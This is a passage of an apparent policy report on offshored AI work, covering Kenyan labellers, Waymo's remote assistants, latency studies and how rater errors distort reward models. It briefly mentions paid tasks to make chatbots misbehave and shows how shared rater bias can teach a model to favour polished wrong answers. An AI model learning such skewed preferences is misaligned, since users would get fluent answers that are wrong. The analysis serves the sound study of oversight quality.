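Job security remains poor. Sama offers no permanent contracts, even to people who have worked there for years. Between contracts it "benches" workers, who wait without pay or benefits for a renewal that may not come. Sama's lowest monthly salary in Kenya is about $238, which is above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of a living wage, partly because Sama's calculation leaves out food for a worker's dependants.

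The most worrying finding for the quality of oversight is that workers are afraid to speak. Sama has a whistleblowing channel and a policy that protects the right to join a union, yet workers told Fairwork that they could lose their next contract if they complained. One said, "Freedom of speech is there on paper but not in practice". A labeller there who notices that the instructions produce wrong labels has a strong reason to keep following them. This is an inference, because Fairwork did not measure accuracy. Studies of pay and quality test it more directly.

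The interviews have limits too. Sama refused Fairwork access to its sites, so Fairwork found workers through unions, scholars, worker organisations and social media. It spoke to 32 current and recent workers, from a workforce of more than 3,300, and unhappy workers are probably overrepresented among them. Sama is poorly placed to object to this, because it would not approve a company-wide survey that could have corrected it.

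### What the workers' organisations want

Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which also represents moderators and audio transcribers, makes many of the same demands. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, its founding president, Joan Kinyua, asked for normal hours, holidays, proper pay, medical cover and an end to arbitrary account closures. She described people who work 18 hours a day and cannot get medical cover for their children. She also wants to know which company she is working for and what its technology will do, because then "I might have better feedback". Meeting this demand could directly improve the work, since someone who knows what a label is for is more likely to spot a bad instruction.

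404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* also reports calls for better mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day labelling pornography and then worked a second job posing as a chatbot in sexual conversations. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

Moderators have their own international body, the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators. Fairwork's standard for safe conditions addresses the main hazard of their job by requiring employers to warn people about violent content before they accept the work, and to protect them from the trauma that repeated exposure can cause. It also requires employers to limit working hours, to 40 a week where national law sets no limit.

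Workers report similar problems in the Philippines, where half of Waymo's assistants are based. In a separate evaluation of Appen, Fairwork (2025) notes that the BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN) wants stronger legal protection for Philippine outsourcing workers. According to People Matters, BIEN has challenged IBPAP to prove its good faith with a living wage. In *BPO workers’ Senate testimony exposes union rights violations*, the Philippine labour rights group CTUHR accuses the labour department of delaying or throwing out cases of illegal dismissal and union-busting.

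Reporting can still lead to official action. After a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck Cebu in September 2025, BIEN's local branch filed a safety complaint against 30 call-centre firms, and Inquirer's *BPO group wants DOLE to investigate alleged rights violation* reports that the labour secretary ordered inspections. None of these disputes is known to involve Waymo's vendors, but they are a reason to ask how those vendors handle complaints.

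### Would moving the jobs help?

Workers who lose their jobs to an onshoring rule don't benefit from better terms elsewhere. In *US call center bill a threat to Pinoy BPO employees*, CTUHR condemns the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act as protectionism. Chanco (2026), in *Serious threat to BPO industry*, explains that companies with more than 30% of their call-centre work abroad would lose access to federal grants and government-backed loans for up to five years. Neither the bill nor the regulator's disclosure rules cover AI training or content moderation, because those workers don't speak to customers by phone.

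The harm would depend largely on which overseers a rule covered. Waymo has about 35 assistants on duty in the Philippines at a time, in an outsourcing industry of about 1.8 million workers, so a rule for vehicles alone would eliminate few jobs. A rule for labellers would eliminate many more, at a time when call-centre workers may need them. Chanco expects AI to shrink the call-centre workforce everywhere, and The Star reports that some Indian outsourcing firms are moving call-centre agents into data labelling.

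Moving the work doesn't guarantee better treatment either. Fortune (2025) reported on a complaint that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had fired Ricardo Levario, a task lead, for raising pay issues. According to the complaint, the firing discouraged colleagues from exercising their rights. Fairwork found that workers at Sama feared speaking up, and the same fear can exist under US law.

But Levario's case also gives supporters of onshoring their best reply. He had a legal right to discuss pay and somewhere to complain when he believed his employer had violated it. Congress can regulate pay, hours and retaliation for work in the United States, but it can't set the minimum wage in Nairobi. Supporters can argue that moving the jobs to the United States is the first step towards better terms, because Congress could then improve them. But Congress may never do so, and the current location rules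 don't include such improvements.

As for the workers left behind, Markey told reporters that Americans should have these jobs, according to Carscoops. This is a judgement about whom a legislator should serve, and evidence about working conditions in Kenya or the Philippines can't refute it. Fairwork instead tries to improve terms where the workers already are. It certifies companies at the top of the supply chain that write its standards into their supplier contracts, but participation is voluntary.

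### Company controls and the power to object

The two arguments against a location rule conflict over what should happen when an overseer disagrees with the company. Waymo's assistants, for example, instantly lose their certification when they make an error and can't advise cars until they are retrained. Under the controls argument, this protects passengers. Someone who accepts the labour argument would worry that it gives assistants a reason to hide mistakes, especially if they lose pay while they retrain, which Waymo doesn't specify.

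The same goes for handling time. Measuring speed can help a company find assistants who are too slow, but it may also lead an assistant who is unsure about a bus's signals to guess instead of asking a supervisor. Assistants will usually know before managers that a target is too tight, and whether managers find out depends on whether assistants can safely tell them.

Waymo encourages tired assistants to log out, and its software then stops sending them requests. Interiano describes stronger protection at Aurora, where staff can take time off for fatigue and report safety concerns under a strict policy against retaliation. Markey's 14 questions covered licences, drug tests and hours, but not pay, job security or the right to complain. McNamara's answers don't cover these either, so readers can't tell from them whether a Philippine assistant could refuse an unsafe workload and keep the job.

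A written policy wouldn't settle whether workers can refuse or report something without losing their jobs, as Sama's workers could testify. Better evidence would be cases in which someone did so and stayed employed. An inspector would have to hear about these cases from the workers themselves. According to Outsource Accelerator, one Philippine senator told labour inspectors to visit outsourcing workers where they work and not rely on managers. TÜV SÜD got inside a Waymo centre, but Waymo mentions no confidential interviews with assistants there. Fairwork held such interviews with Sama's workers but couldn't get inside the building.

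## Whether distance harms live supervision of vehicles and robots

Markey's first objection to Waymo's Philippine centres was that a signal with farther to travel may arrive too late. How much this matters depends mostly on whether the remote worker is driving the vehicle or giving guidance when its software requests it.

### The delays that companies reported

Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these one-way figures.

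| Company | Typical latency (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | None published |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 | None published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | None published |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to assistant, 80 back | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

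Waymo argues that distance matters less than the network route, because its centres in Arizona and Michigan have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that the gap between Waymo's domestic and overseas figures undermines this claim. Both have a point, because distance adds little latency within the United States but much more across the Pacific. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so 1,000 miles adds about 8 milliseconds, which is easy to miss in rounded figures. Manila is about 11,200 kilometres from San Francisco, so a signal needs at least 56 milliseconds to get there. Distance therefore probably explains around half of Waymo's 100-millisecond gap, with indirect cable routes and network equipment explaining the rest.

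Some domestic connections are slow too. Motional's assistants in Las Vegas see the road 300 milliseconds late, which is longer than the figure for Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, but the companies may not have measured the same thing. One company can include the time its software takes to compress the video, and another can leave it out. Over the whole loop, from the car to the assistant and back, Waymo's Philippine centres have the longest typical delay, at about 500 milliseconds, compared with 380 for Motional.

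Typical figures also don't show the longest delays. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research in which remote drivers coped better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. Delays on mobile networks vary a lot. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, cite US measurements that averaged about 82 milliseconds in one set of city drives and reached 358 in another study. The radio link between the car and the nearest mast is the same wherever the assistant works, so some of this variation would remain after a move to Michigan. Waymo published only medians, so outsiders can't tell how long the slower half of its signals take, or whether slow signals are more common from Manila.

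### What 100 milliseconds means on the road

A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres a second, so it travels 1.3 metres during an extra 100 milliseconds of delay. A remote driver faces this delay twice, because the video arrives late and so do the driver's commands. If a child runs into the road, the car travels an extra 2.7 metres before the driver's braking takes effect. Delay also makes steering harder, because the driver corrects a drift that has already grown, sees no response for a moment, and may then correct too much. Some remote drivers cope by moving a little and waiting to see the result.

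An assistant spends far longer reading the question and thinking than the signal spends in transit. Waymo told Markey that its average time from request to answer, including transmission, is "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, a car that kept moving at 30 mph would cover 67 metres before the answer arrived, and the longer route to the Philippines would account for only 2.7 metres of that. An assistant in Michigan would therefore also answer too late to help in an emergency, though slightly sooner than one in Manila.

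The companies therefore design their cars not to wait for a person when a crash is imminent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a nine-year-old crossed between queuing vehicles in front of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. The car braked by itself but still hit the child, who had minor injuries. The assistant became involved only after the collision.

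Delay matters least when a car has already stopped before requesting help. Motional says its requests typically come from cars that are stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's cars also send requests while driving, but Waymo says they resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers. A stopped car still faces the risk that the scene will change after it sends the picture. A cyclist may ride into the suggested path, for example, and Waymo cites a video in which its car waited for one before following an assistant's advice. This kind of check protects against outdated advice, but much less well against a wrong answer to something the car couldn't work out for itself.

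Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. Judging by the arithmetic, 100 milliseconds is probably far below that level. A lost connection is more serious, because the car may have to stop and wait in a bad place. The companies say their cars will pull over, but Markey's office objects that this assumes a car can always get off the road without help. A regulator would learn more about this risk from the number of dropped connections at each centre than from the median delay.

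### Experiments on remote driving

Markey's office warns that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and cites a 2019 simulator experiment. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise the experiment as finding that an added delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly harm driving. At 300 milliseconds, driving became clearly worse in complex tasks, such as steering around cones, but was often tolerable in simple or slow ones.

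Simulator studies usually measure the whole delay between a driver's action and its visible result, while the companies reported one-way delays. If Waymo's signals take equally long in both directions, its round-trip delays are about 300 milliseconds from the United States and about 500 from the Philippines. Waymo doesn't use remote driving, but these totals suggest that if it did, even its American staff would be working at a delay that caused trouble in the 2019 experiment.

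Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) tested shorter delays in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*. They had 29 students drive a simulated city route with pedestrian crossings, overtaking and traffic lights. The students did not do significantly worse at 150 milliseconds than at 50, although their steering and braking were slightly sharper. A sample of 29 could easily miss a small effect. The paper also describes an earlier simulation with a 500-millisecond delay, the same as the estimate for Waymo's loop from the Philippines. Drivers went 30% slower and strayed about two and a half times as far from their path. A display that predicted the vehicle's current position cut the straying by 35%, so better software can offset some of the effect of distance.

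Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found smaller effects. Their 25 participants drove in a simulator with a baseline delay of about 413 milliseconds, to which the researchers added 100 or 300 more. The extra delay increased the drivers' workload but made their driving only modestly worse. Because the baseline delay was so long, the experiment can't show the effect of going from a fast connection to a mediocre one. It also showed that picture quality matters separately from delay. With fairly clear video, an extra 300 milliseconds left average speed within 2 km/h of the best condition, but with heavily compressed video the researchers could not establish that speed stayed within that range.

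Some of the delay comes from the vehicle. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a test with a real car, the steering took up to 750 milliseconds to follow a command, largely because of the car's control system. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed remote driving on the streets of Las Vegas and found that drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience.

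These results support strict limits on delay and speed for remote driving. Requiring remote drivers to be in the United States would be a crude way to limit delay. It would exclude Manila, where the delay would probably be too long for ordinary traffic, but it would also exclude Tijuana, which is a few miles from San Diego, while allowing Michigan, which is much farther away. Setting a maximum latency, and requiring the car to stop when the connection exceeds it, would address the danger directly.

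### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's staff can drive its cars remotely, and the company's rules resemble those the experiments would support. In its letter of 26 March 2026, Tesla told Markey that an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. The software first checks the connection and the car's condition. Remote driving lets staff move a car that would otherwise have to wait for someone to fetch it. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

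Remote operators have still crashed cars. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes from Tesla's filings with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. In July 2025, an operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade in Austin at about 9 mph. The collision scraped the car's front wing and tyre even though a safety monitor was on board, according to the filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In May, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston hit a tree stump at 2 mph.

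These crashes happened even though Tesla's remote staff all work in the United States. Delay may have contributed, but Tesla has published no latency figures. Tesla called the stump "hidden", and a car travelling at 2 mph moves less than 30 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay, so the problem in Houston was more likely the operator's view than the delay.

Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. That would be true however safe the practice was, because successful interventions don't produce crash reports. Tesla won't say how many have succeeded, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Tesla's letter to Markey also didn't answer his question about every crash in which remote staff played a part, although the first two had already happened. The public learned what happened in those crashes only when Tesla released its crash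 narratives in May.

### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a remote assistant happened on 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the investigators' preliminary account. An empty Waymo car was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction on a wide, undivided road. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road.

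While the car waited for a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active, a fourth driver passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, then wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus too, followed by the driver behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

The assistant's licence and connection, which Markey's office questioned, probably don't explain the error. Waymo's foreign licences belong to its Philippine staff, so the assistant in Michigan almost certainly had an American one. An ordinary delay is also unlikely to be the cause. The bus had its lights on and its arms out before the car sent its question, so an image from 150 or 250 milliseconds earlier would have shown the same thing. A frozen or blurred picture, a bad camera angle or haste could have caused the error. The NTSB hasn't yet said what the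 assistant could see, how long the answer took or what caused the error.

One error in Michigan is very weak evidence about whether assistants in the Philippines do better or worse. If the two groups answer equal numbers of such questions and are equally accurate, the first mistake to become public has a one-in-two chance of coming from the United States. If the Philippine staff instead make twice as many mistakes, the chance is one in three. A single American mistake is therefore only 1.5 times as likely in the first case, which should barely change anyone's mind.

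The bus problem also goes well beyond this assistant. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 documented cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in the city, all before the January incident. Waymo changed its software, but cars continued to pass buses, and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026 as a result. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The number of these cars that asked a person for help isn't public. If most of them didn't, the location of Waymo's assistants has little to do with the problem.

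### Whether a US licence would help

To answer the Austin question, the assistant only had to see whether the signals were on. The car had already stopped, so the answer didn't require any knowledge of traffic law, and a written driving test wouldn't have helped much.

Other questions do depend on the law, and an American licence doesn't reliably show that someone knows the answers to those either. In Ohio, for instance, oncoming drivers don't have to stop for a school bus on a road with four or more lanes, but the law required them to on the undivided road in Austin. A careful Ohio driver applying the rule from home could have wrongly told the car to go.

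Licences do give some evidence of experience. Someone who has driven in American cities for ten years has seen many school buses and knows where their lights and stop arms are. An assistant who has never seen a stop arm in use has to learn this in training. Tesla appears to value such experience, since it requires applicants to have held a US licence for three years and prefers those who have driven for ride-hailing services and know the local rules. But a licence shows only that its holder is allowed to drive, and the holder may have hardly driven since the test.

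The argument is much stronger for remote drivers, who need the skills that a practical driving test examines. For assistants, a regulator could require an exam on the rules and road features of each city they serve, with the same pass mark in Michigan and Manila. Waymo's own training and tests may already cover this, but it doesn't publish the exam or the pass rates, so outsiders can't compare them with those for a state licence.

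### Night work and time zones

Robotaxis and driverless trucks run at night, so a company whose staff are all in one country needs some of them to work overnight, when people are less alert. Interiano told Markey that Aurora runs 12-hour day and night shifts, in alternating weeks of four and three days. If a truck in Texas needs help at 4 a.m., the person in Texas or Pennsylvania who responds may have been at work since the previous evening.

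Staff on the other side of the world can avoid this. Manila is 16 hours ahead of California in winter, so 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in California is 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. in Manila. Waymo gave Markey 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. as examples of shifts, but didn't say which centres use them. If Manila worked only the first two, it would cover California from 1 p.m. until 6 the next morning, and American staff could cover the rest on an early shift. Almost nobody except the US emergency team would have to work all night.

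But Waymo may not divide the work this way. It wants each centre to be able to take over from another, which is easier if all of them have people on duty at all hours. If it instead schedules Philippine staff to match the American day, as many call centres do, the advantage becomes a disadvantage, because the morning rush in California begins at around midnight in Manila.

Fatigue also depends on the length of the shift and the breaks. May Mobility's assistants work only during the day, for just under seven active hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Tesla's work about seven and a half active hours a shift and no more than five days in a row. Both schedules are probably easier on concentration than Aurora's 12-hour night shift, although Aurora doesn't say how much of that shift its assistants spend helping trucks.

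Night-shift fatigue doesn't easily explain the Austin error, because the assistant replied from Novi, Michigan, at 8:55 a.m. It was then 9:55 p.m. in Manila, close to the end of Waymo's afternoon shift. The assistant in Michigan might still have been tired, but NTSB hasn't said when their shift began. No company has published its error rates by time of day or hours worked.

### Shop robots in Tokyo, operators in Manila

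Remote control across borders is already routine in a setting with less at stake. Since 2022, the Tokyo start-up Telexistence has put shelf-restocking robots in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores in the city. About 60 people at the Manila office of Astro Robotics monitor the robots around the clock, according to a report by the news site Rest of World quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to help pick it up.

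This combines two jobs that vehicle companies try to keep separate. The operator mostly watches but occasionally takes direct control, much as a remote driver does. People step in about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*.

Sixty people on 40-hour weeks can keep about 14 on duty at all times, so with one robot in each of 300 stores, each operator would have about 21 robots. Waymo has one assistant on duty for every 43 cars, but its assistants don't watch the cars between requests. If each robot needed a person for 4% of its working time, an operator with 21 robots would spend more than 80% of a shift helping them and have little time left to watch the others. The 4% may therefore be a share of tasks rather than working time.

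Pay is an obvious reason for the arrangement. Slashdot puts the operators' wages at $250 to $315 a month. In 2022, an advertisement for pilots for Telexistence's robots offered 1,450 yen an hour, according to SoraNews24's *Convenience store robot pilots wanted, wages start at 1450 yen per hour* (2022). For 160 hours a month, that is about $1,500 at 2025 exchange rates, roughly five to six times as much. A labor shortage may be another reason. In Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, the founder of Astro Robotics also says it is hard to find people in Japan to stock shelves at all.

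The robots show that a person in another country can control a machine by hand well enough for a business to rely on it, but not that this would be safe on a road. Manila is only about 3,000 kilometres from Tokyo, so the signal travels roughly a quarter of the distance it would to San Francisco. The robot also stays in place while the operator works, and a mistake usually means another dropped can. Manila is just one hour behind Tokyo, so helping a robot at night in Japan requires someone in Manila to work through the night, which a more distant time zone could avoid.

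The operators' work also trains AI systems that could eventually replace them. Motional similarly says that paths its assistants have reviewed can become training data for its cars. If nobody catches a wrong answer before training, it can therefore affect more than one machine, even when the immediate mistake is harmless.

### The comparison that nobody has published

Neither side can show how often assistants at each site are wrong on the same kind of request. A raw comparison of Waymo's centres would be misleading, because the American emergency team handles the hardest events and would probably make more mistakes even if its members were more skilled. A fair test would compare answers to the same type of question, from the same city and time of day, by people with similar experience. The data would also need to be recent, because the mix of requests changes quickly. Motional says that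 unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%.

Waymo is well placed to run this test and has the logs it would need. Its assistants return to a general pool after each request. If the software matches them to new requests by certification, regardless of location, similar requests go to Michigan or Manila largely by chance, almost as in a randomised experiment.

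The number of answers needed depends on how rare mistakes are. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of answers to check at each group of centres is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If American staff made one mistake in 1,000 answers and Philippine staff made two, Waymo would need to check about 23,500 answers from each group, or 47,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That should be feasible. Musicant and colleagues report that Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, needed human help about every four to five miles. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Even if they received answers only one-hundredth as often per mile as Cruise's cars needed help, Waymo would collect enough in about six weeks.

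The results should also separate harmless mistakes, such as confusing a clean seat with a dirty one, from dangerous ones, such as a wrong answer about a school bus. They should also show whether the car rejected the bad advice. Dangerous mistakes are presumably much rarer, so a regulator would need months of data, perhaps from several companies, to compare them reliably.

Only the companies can count the wrong answers that remote staff give, because most of the cars' requests for help are about things no outside camera records. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that most reports of these incidents come from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that catch drivers who fail to stop. Koopman expects the investigators' final report to take 12 to 24 months, and it will cover only a small set of incidents in one city.

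## Whether place or working terms decide how well people label and rate

A labeller's or rater's mistake harms nobody at first, whereas a remote assistant's wrong answer can put a car at risk within seconds. The mistake becomes one of thousands of examples from which a model learns, so it may never show up as an incident. Anyone who wants to bring this work home to improve quality has to show that people abroad make more mistakes, and that they do so because of their location rather than how employers pay, train and hurry them.

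### How a wrong pick reaches the model

Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, so the true share p is 0.8. Some ratings come out backwards because a rater misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. If a random fraction e of the ratings flips like this, A can win a comparison in two ways. Either the rater prefers A and the rating survives, or the rater prefers B and the rating flips:

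observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

The reward model learns a gap between the scores of A and B equal to the log-odds of the observed share, ln(share / (1 − share)). This is the standard formula for rater preferences, solved for the gap.

| Fraction of ratings flipped (e) | Observed share for A | Reward gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
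| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

When a fifth of the ratings flip, the gap shrinks by almost half. A still comes out ahead, as it does at any error rate below 50%, so the developer can offset random error by collecting more ratings. The developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many to tell which of two nearly equal answers people prefer, or 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1 and 2.8 times at e = 0.2. If it has measured e, it can also solve the equation for p and recover the original 0.8.

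Collecting more ratings doesn't correct a bias that raters share. Suppose answer A is correct but dull, answer B is wrong but well written, and 40% of raters can't check the facts and choose B for its style. If the other 60% choose A four times in five, A gets only 48% of the votes. The reward model learns to score B slightly higher, and a million more ratings from the same kinds of people would only make that result more certain.

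Random error can also do lasting harm if it affects some qualities more than others. Suppose accuracy is worth 1.39 points and a friendly tone is worth 1 point, so an accurate answer should beat a friendly one. If raters judge tone reliably but get a fifth of their accuracy judgements backwards, accuracy counts for only 0.75 points. The friendly answer then wins, and the chatbot learns to favour friendliness over accuracy.

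Tiredness and boredom probably cause mostly scattered errors. A bad instruction, a deadline too short for checking facts, or a chatbot that many raters secretly consult is more dangerous because it skews raters' judgments in the same direction.

### What pay changes

*The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, 2015) comes closest of any study to separating the effects of pay and place, but it is now more than ten years old. It studied American and Indian workers on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and measured quality by internal consistency, which is high when a person answers similar survey questions in similar ways. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* (Keith, Tay and Harms, 2017) reports that pay made no significant difference among the Americans. Among the Indians,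 it reports, consistency rose when pay was above the minimum wage and fell when pay was far above it, but both changes were so small that they may have been due to chance.

This is limited evidence about labelling, because someone can answer a questionnaire consistently and still mislabel a cyclist. The result also concerns the effect of pay within each country, so it doesn't show whether Americans and Indians would label the same images equally well for the same money.

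Pay affected how people worked. Litman's *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk* looked at 30 studies on the site and found that low-paid workers were more likely to abandon a task and spent less time on each question.

Other older MTurk studies disagree about whether pay affects quality. Keith and colleagues cite several experiments in which financial incentives didn't make the work more accurate. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* found that pay affected workers' satisfaction and whether they dropped out, but not their performance. The paper's explanation is that even underpaid workers try to do a good job because clients can reject bad work and refuse to pay for it. But Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that the level and structure of pay substantially affected effort and attention. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues,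 in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found in randomised experiments that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks.

These results could all be right if money matters mainly where extra effort changes the answer and the client can't easily spot poor work. One respondent in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* described something like this, writing that people given an underpaid task "will probably rush through". But most of these studies date from before workers could paste a task into a chatbot, which makes it much easier to submit poor work that looks good.

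*Bias in the Loop* (2025) is more recent and closer to today's work. Participants checked suggested labels that appeared to come from an AI and contained errors planted by the researchers. Paying for performance had no significant effect on any of four measures of quality. People who spent more time on the task were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also wrongly changed more labels that had been right. This doesn't prove that giving people more time would help, because careful people may work more slowly. Accurate and inaccurate annotations both took 55 seconds on average. Accuracy fell to 31% when finding the error required a conceptual understanding of the labelling rules. Training might help people find those errors, though a bonus is unlikely to.

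A company that pays for effort also has to detect it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which the annotator chooses how much effort to make and the company has to infer it from the finished labels. Golden questions, whose right answers the company already knows, make this easier. Suppose the company accepts a 10% error rate and wants an 80% chance of catching a rater who is wrong 20% of the time. By a standard calculation at the 5% significance level, it needs about 85 golden questions for each rater. At five minutes each, they take about seven hours, which the company has to pay for without getting any new data. Golden questions also don't work for tasks that have no right answer, such as choosing between two poems.

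Some evidence suggests that place changes how well pay motivates people. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* re-analysed an experiment in which MTurk workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. Some earned an extra cent for every 100 presses, while others received only encouragement, such as being told that most people pressed more than 2,000 times. Money worked better overall, and its advantage was larger in Western, rich and industrialised cultures. The same bonus might therefore motivate workers less in India than in Ohio. But pressing keys takes effort and no judgement, so the experiment can't show which group would rate chatbot answers more accurately.

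### Deadlines and missing expertise in the United States

When pay is fixed per task, people who work more carefully earn less per hour. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that flat rates can leave slower or more careful annotators with very low effective wages, and recommends hourly rates based on how long the work takes. A Telus rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a rater may get five minutes to check whether a three-hour YouTube video breaks the rules. A rater who takes ten minutes is still paid for only five. At $14 an hour, which other Telus raters said they earned, that comes to $7 per hour worked.

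A former worker at Outlier, a crowdwork platform owned by Scale AI, described harsher deadlines. Some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing, the worker said, while others gave workers two hours to make a chatbot misbehave and paid nothing if it didn't. The second rule is an odd way to test safety because it pays people for finding a failure but not for honestly reporting that they couldn't find one.

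The survey behind these accounts ran from April to July 2025, and its organisers interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents. The percentages may be too high, since the survey probably attracted dissatisfied workers, but many of the questions concern conditions that affect accuracy:

- More than 60% had skipped tasks or passed them up the chain because the time allowed was too short, and 33% did so every week.
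- Only 14% said their employer's standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear.
- Only 15% called their training highly effective, while 36% called it not effective.

In the survey, 87% said they regularly get tasks for which they lack training, but that includes people to whom this happens about once a month. Still, 46% said it happens several times a week or more. One GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using written guidelines that didn't cover many of the AI responses. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work. That is one person's estimate, but confusing instructions can mislead many raters in the same way.

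Skipping a task protects the data if the task goes to someone who can do it well. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, Google changed its rules on skipping for GlobalLogic's raters in December 2024. The guidelines had told raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, for example in coding or maths. The new instructions told them to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. One contractor replied that the point of skipping was to pass the task to "someone better".

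Google answered that raters also judge style and format, that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", and that in aggregate the ratings help measure how well its systems work. This is a partial defence. Someone with no medical training can tell whether an answer is well organised, and Google could use the notes to set aside that person's view of the medicine. Google didn't say in its statement whether it does this. If it doesn't, a well-written wrong answer can again beat a dull, correct one. Even if Google uses the ratings only for measurement, they can mislead it about which of two models is better.

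Having experts on staff doesn't help if the company ignores what they know. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited people for their knowledge of biology but gave them nearly all the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their answers. Managers often preferred not to deal with appeals and told workers to raise their average by doing more tasks.

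Complaints about speed at Google's contractors aren't new. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* described contractors for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, who reportedly earned as little as $14 an hour for reviewing answers very quickly. Raters may also run into trouble when they try to compare notes. Ricardo Levario, the task lead whose dismissal led to a complaint against GlobalLogic, told Fortune that the company introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. Restricting what raters can say to one another could make it harder for them to learn that they are all struggling with the same instruction.

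### Hours, scores and the bench in Kenya

*Life After Meta* (2026) reports on a survey of Kenyan data workers by WageIndicator, an organisation that collects information on wages. WageIndicator designed and distributed the survey with the Data Labelers Association while more than 1,000 people were losing their jobs because of Meta's departure from Kenya. Only 57 people completed it, all anonymous volunteers. Their average age was about 27 and most had a bachelor's degree, so a lack of general education would poorly explain any mistakes they make.

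| | US survey, 2025 | WageIndicator's Kenyan survey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 160 | 57 |
| How people heard of it | Social media and worker networks | Through the Data Labelers Association |
| Pay | Median $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week | About $200 in the previous month from the main employer or platform |
| Unpaid time | 66% wait at least three hours a week for tasks | Women averaged 20 unpaid hours a month |
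| Financial strain | 25% rely on public assistance | Two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover living and work costs |

Pay differs greatly between the two countries, but workers in both work unpaid hours and struggle to live on what they earn. Most of the Kenyans earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, adjusted for hours, although that minimum didn't apply to their work. Some men had worked 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week, not counting unpaid work. Six in ten respondents called the work mentally exhausting.

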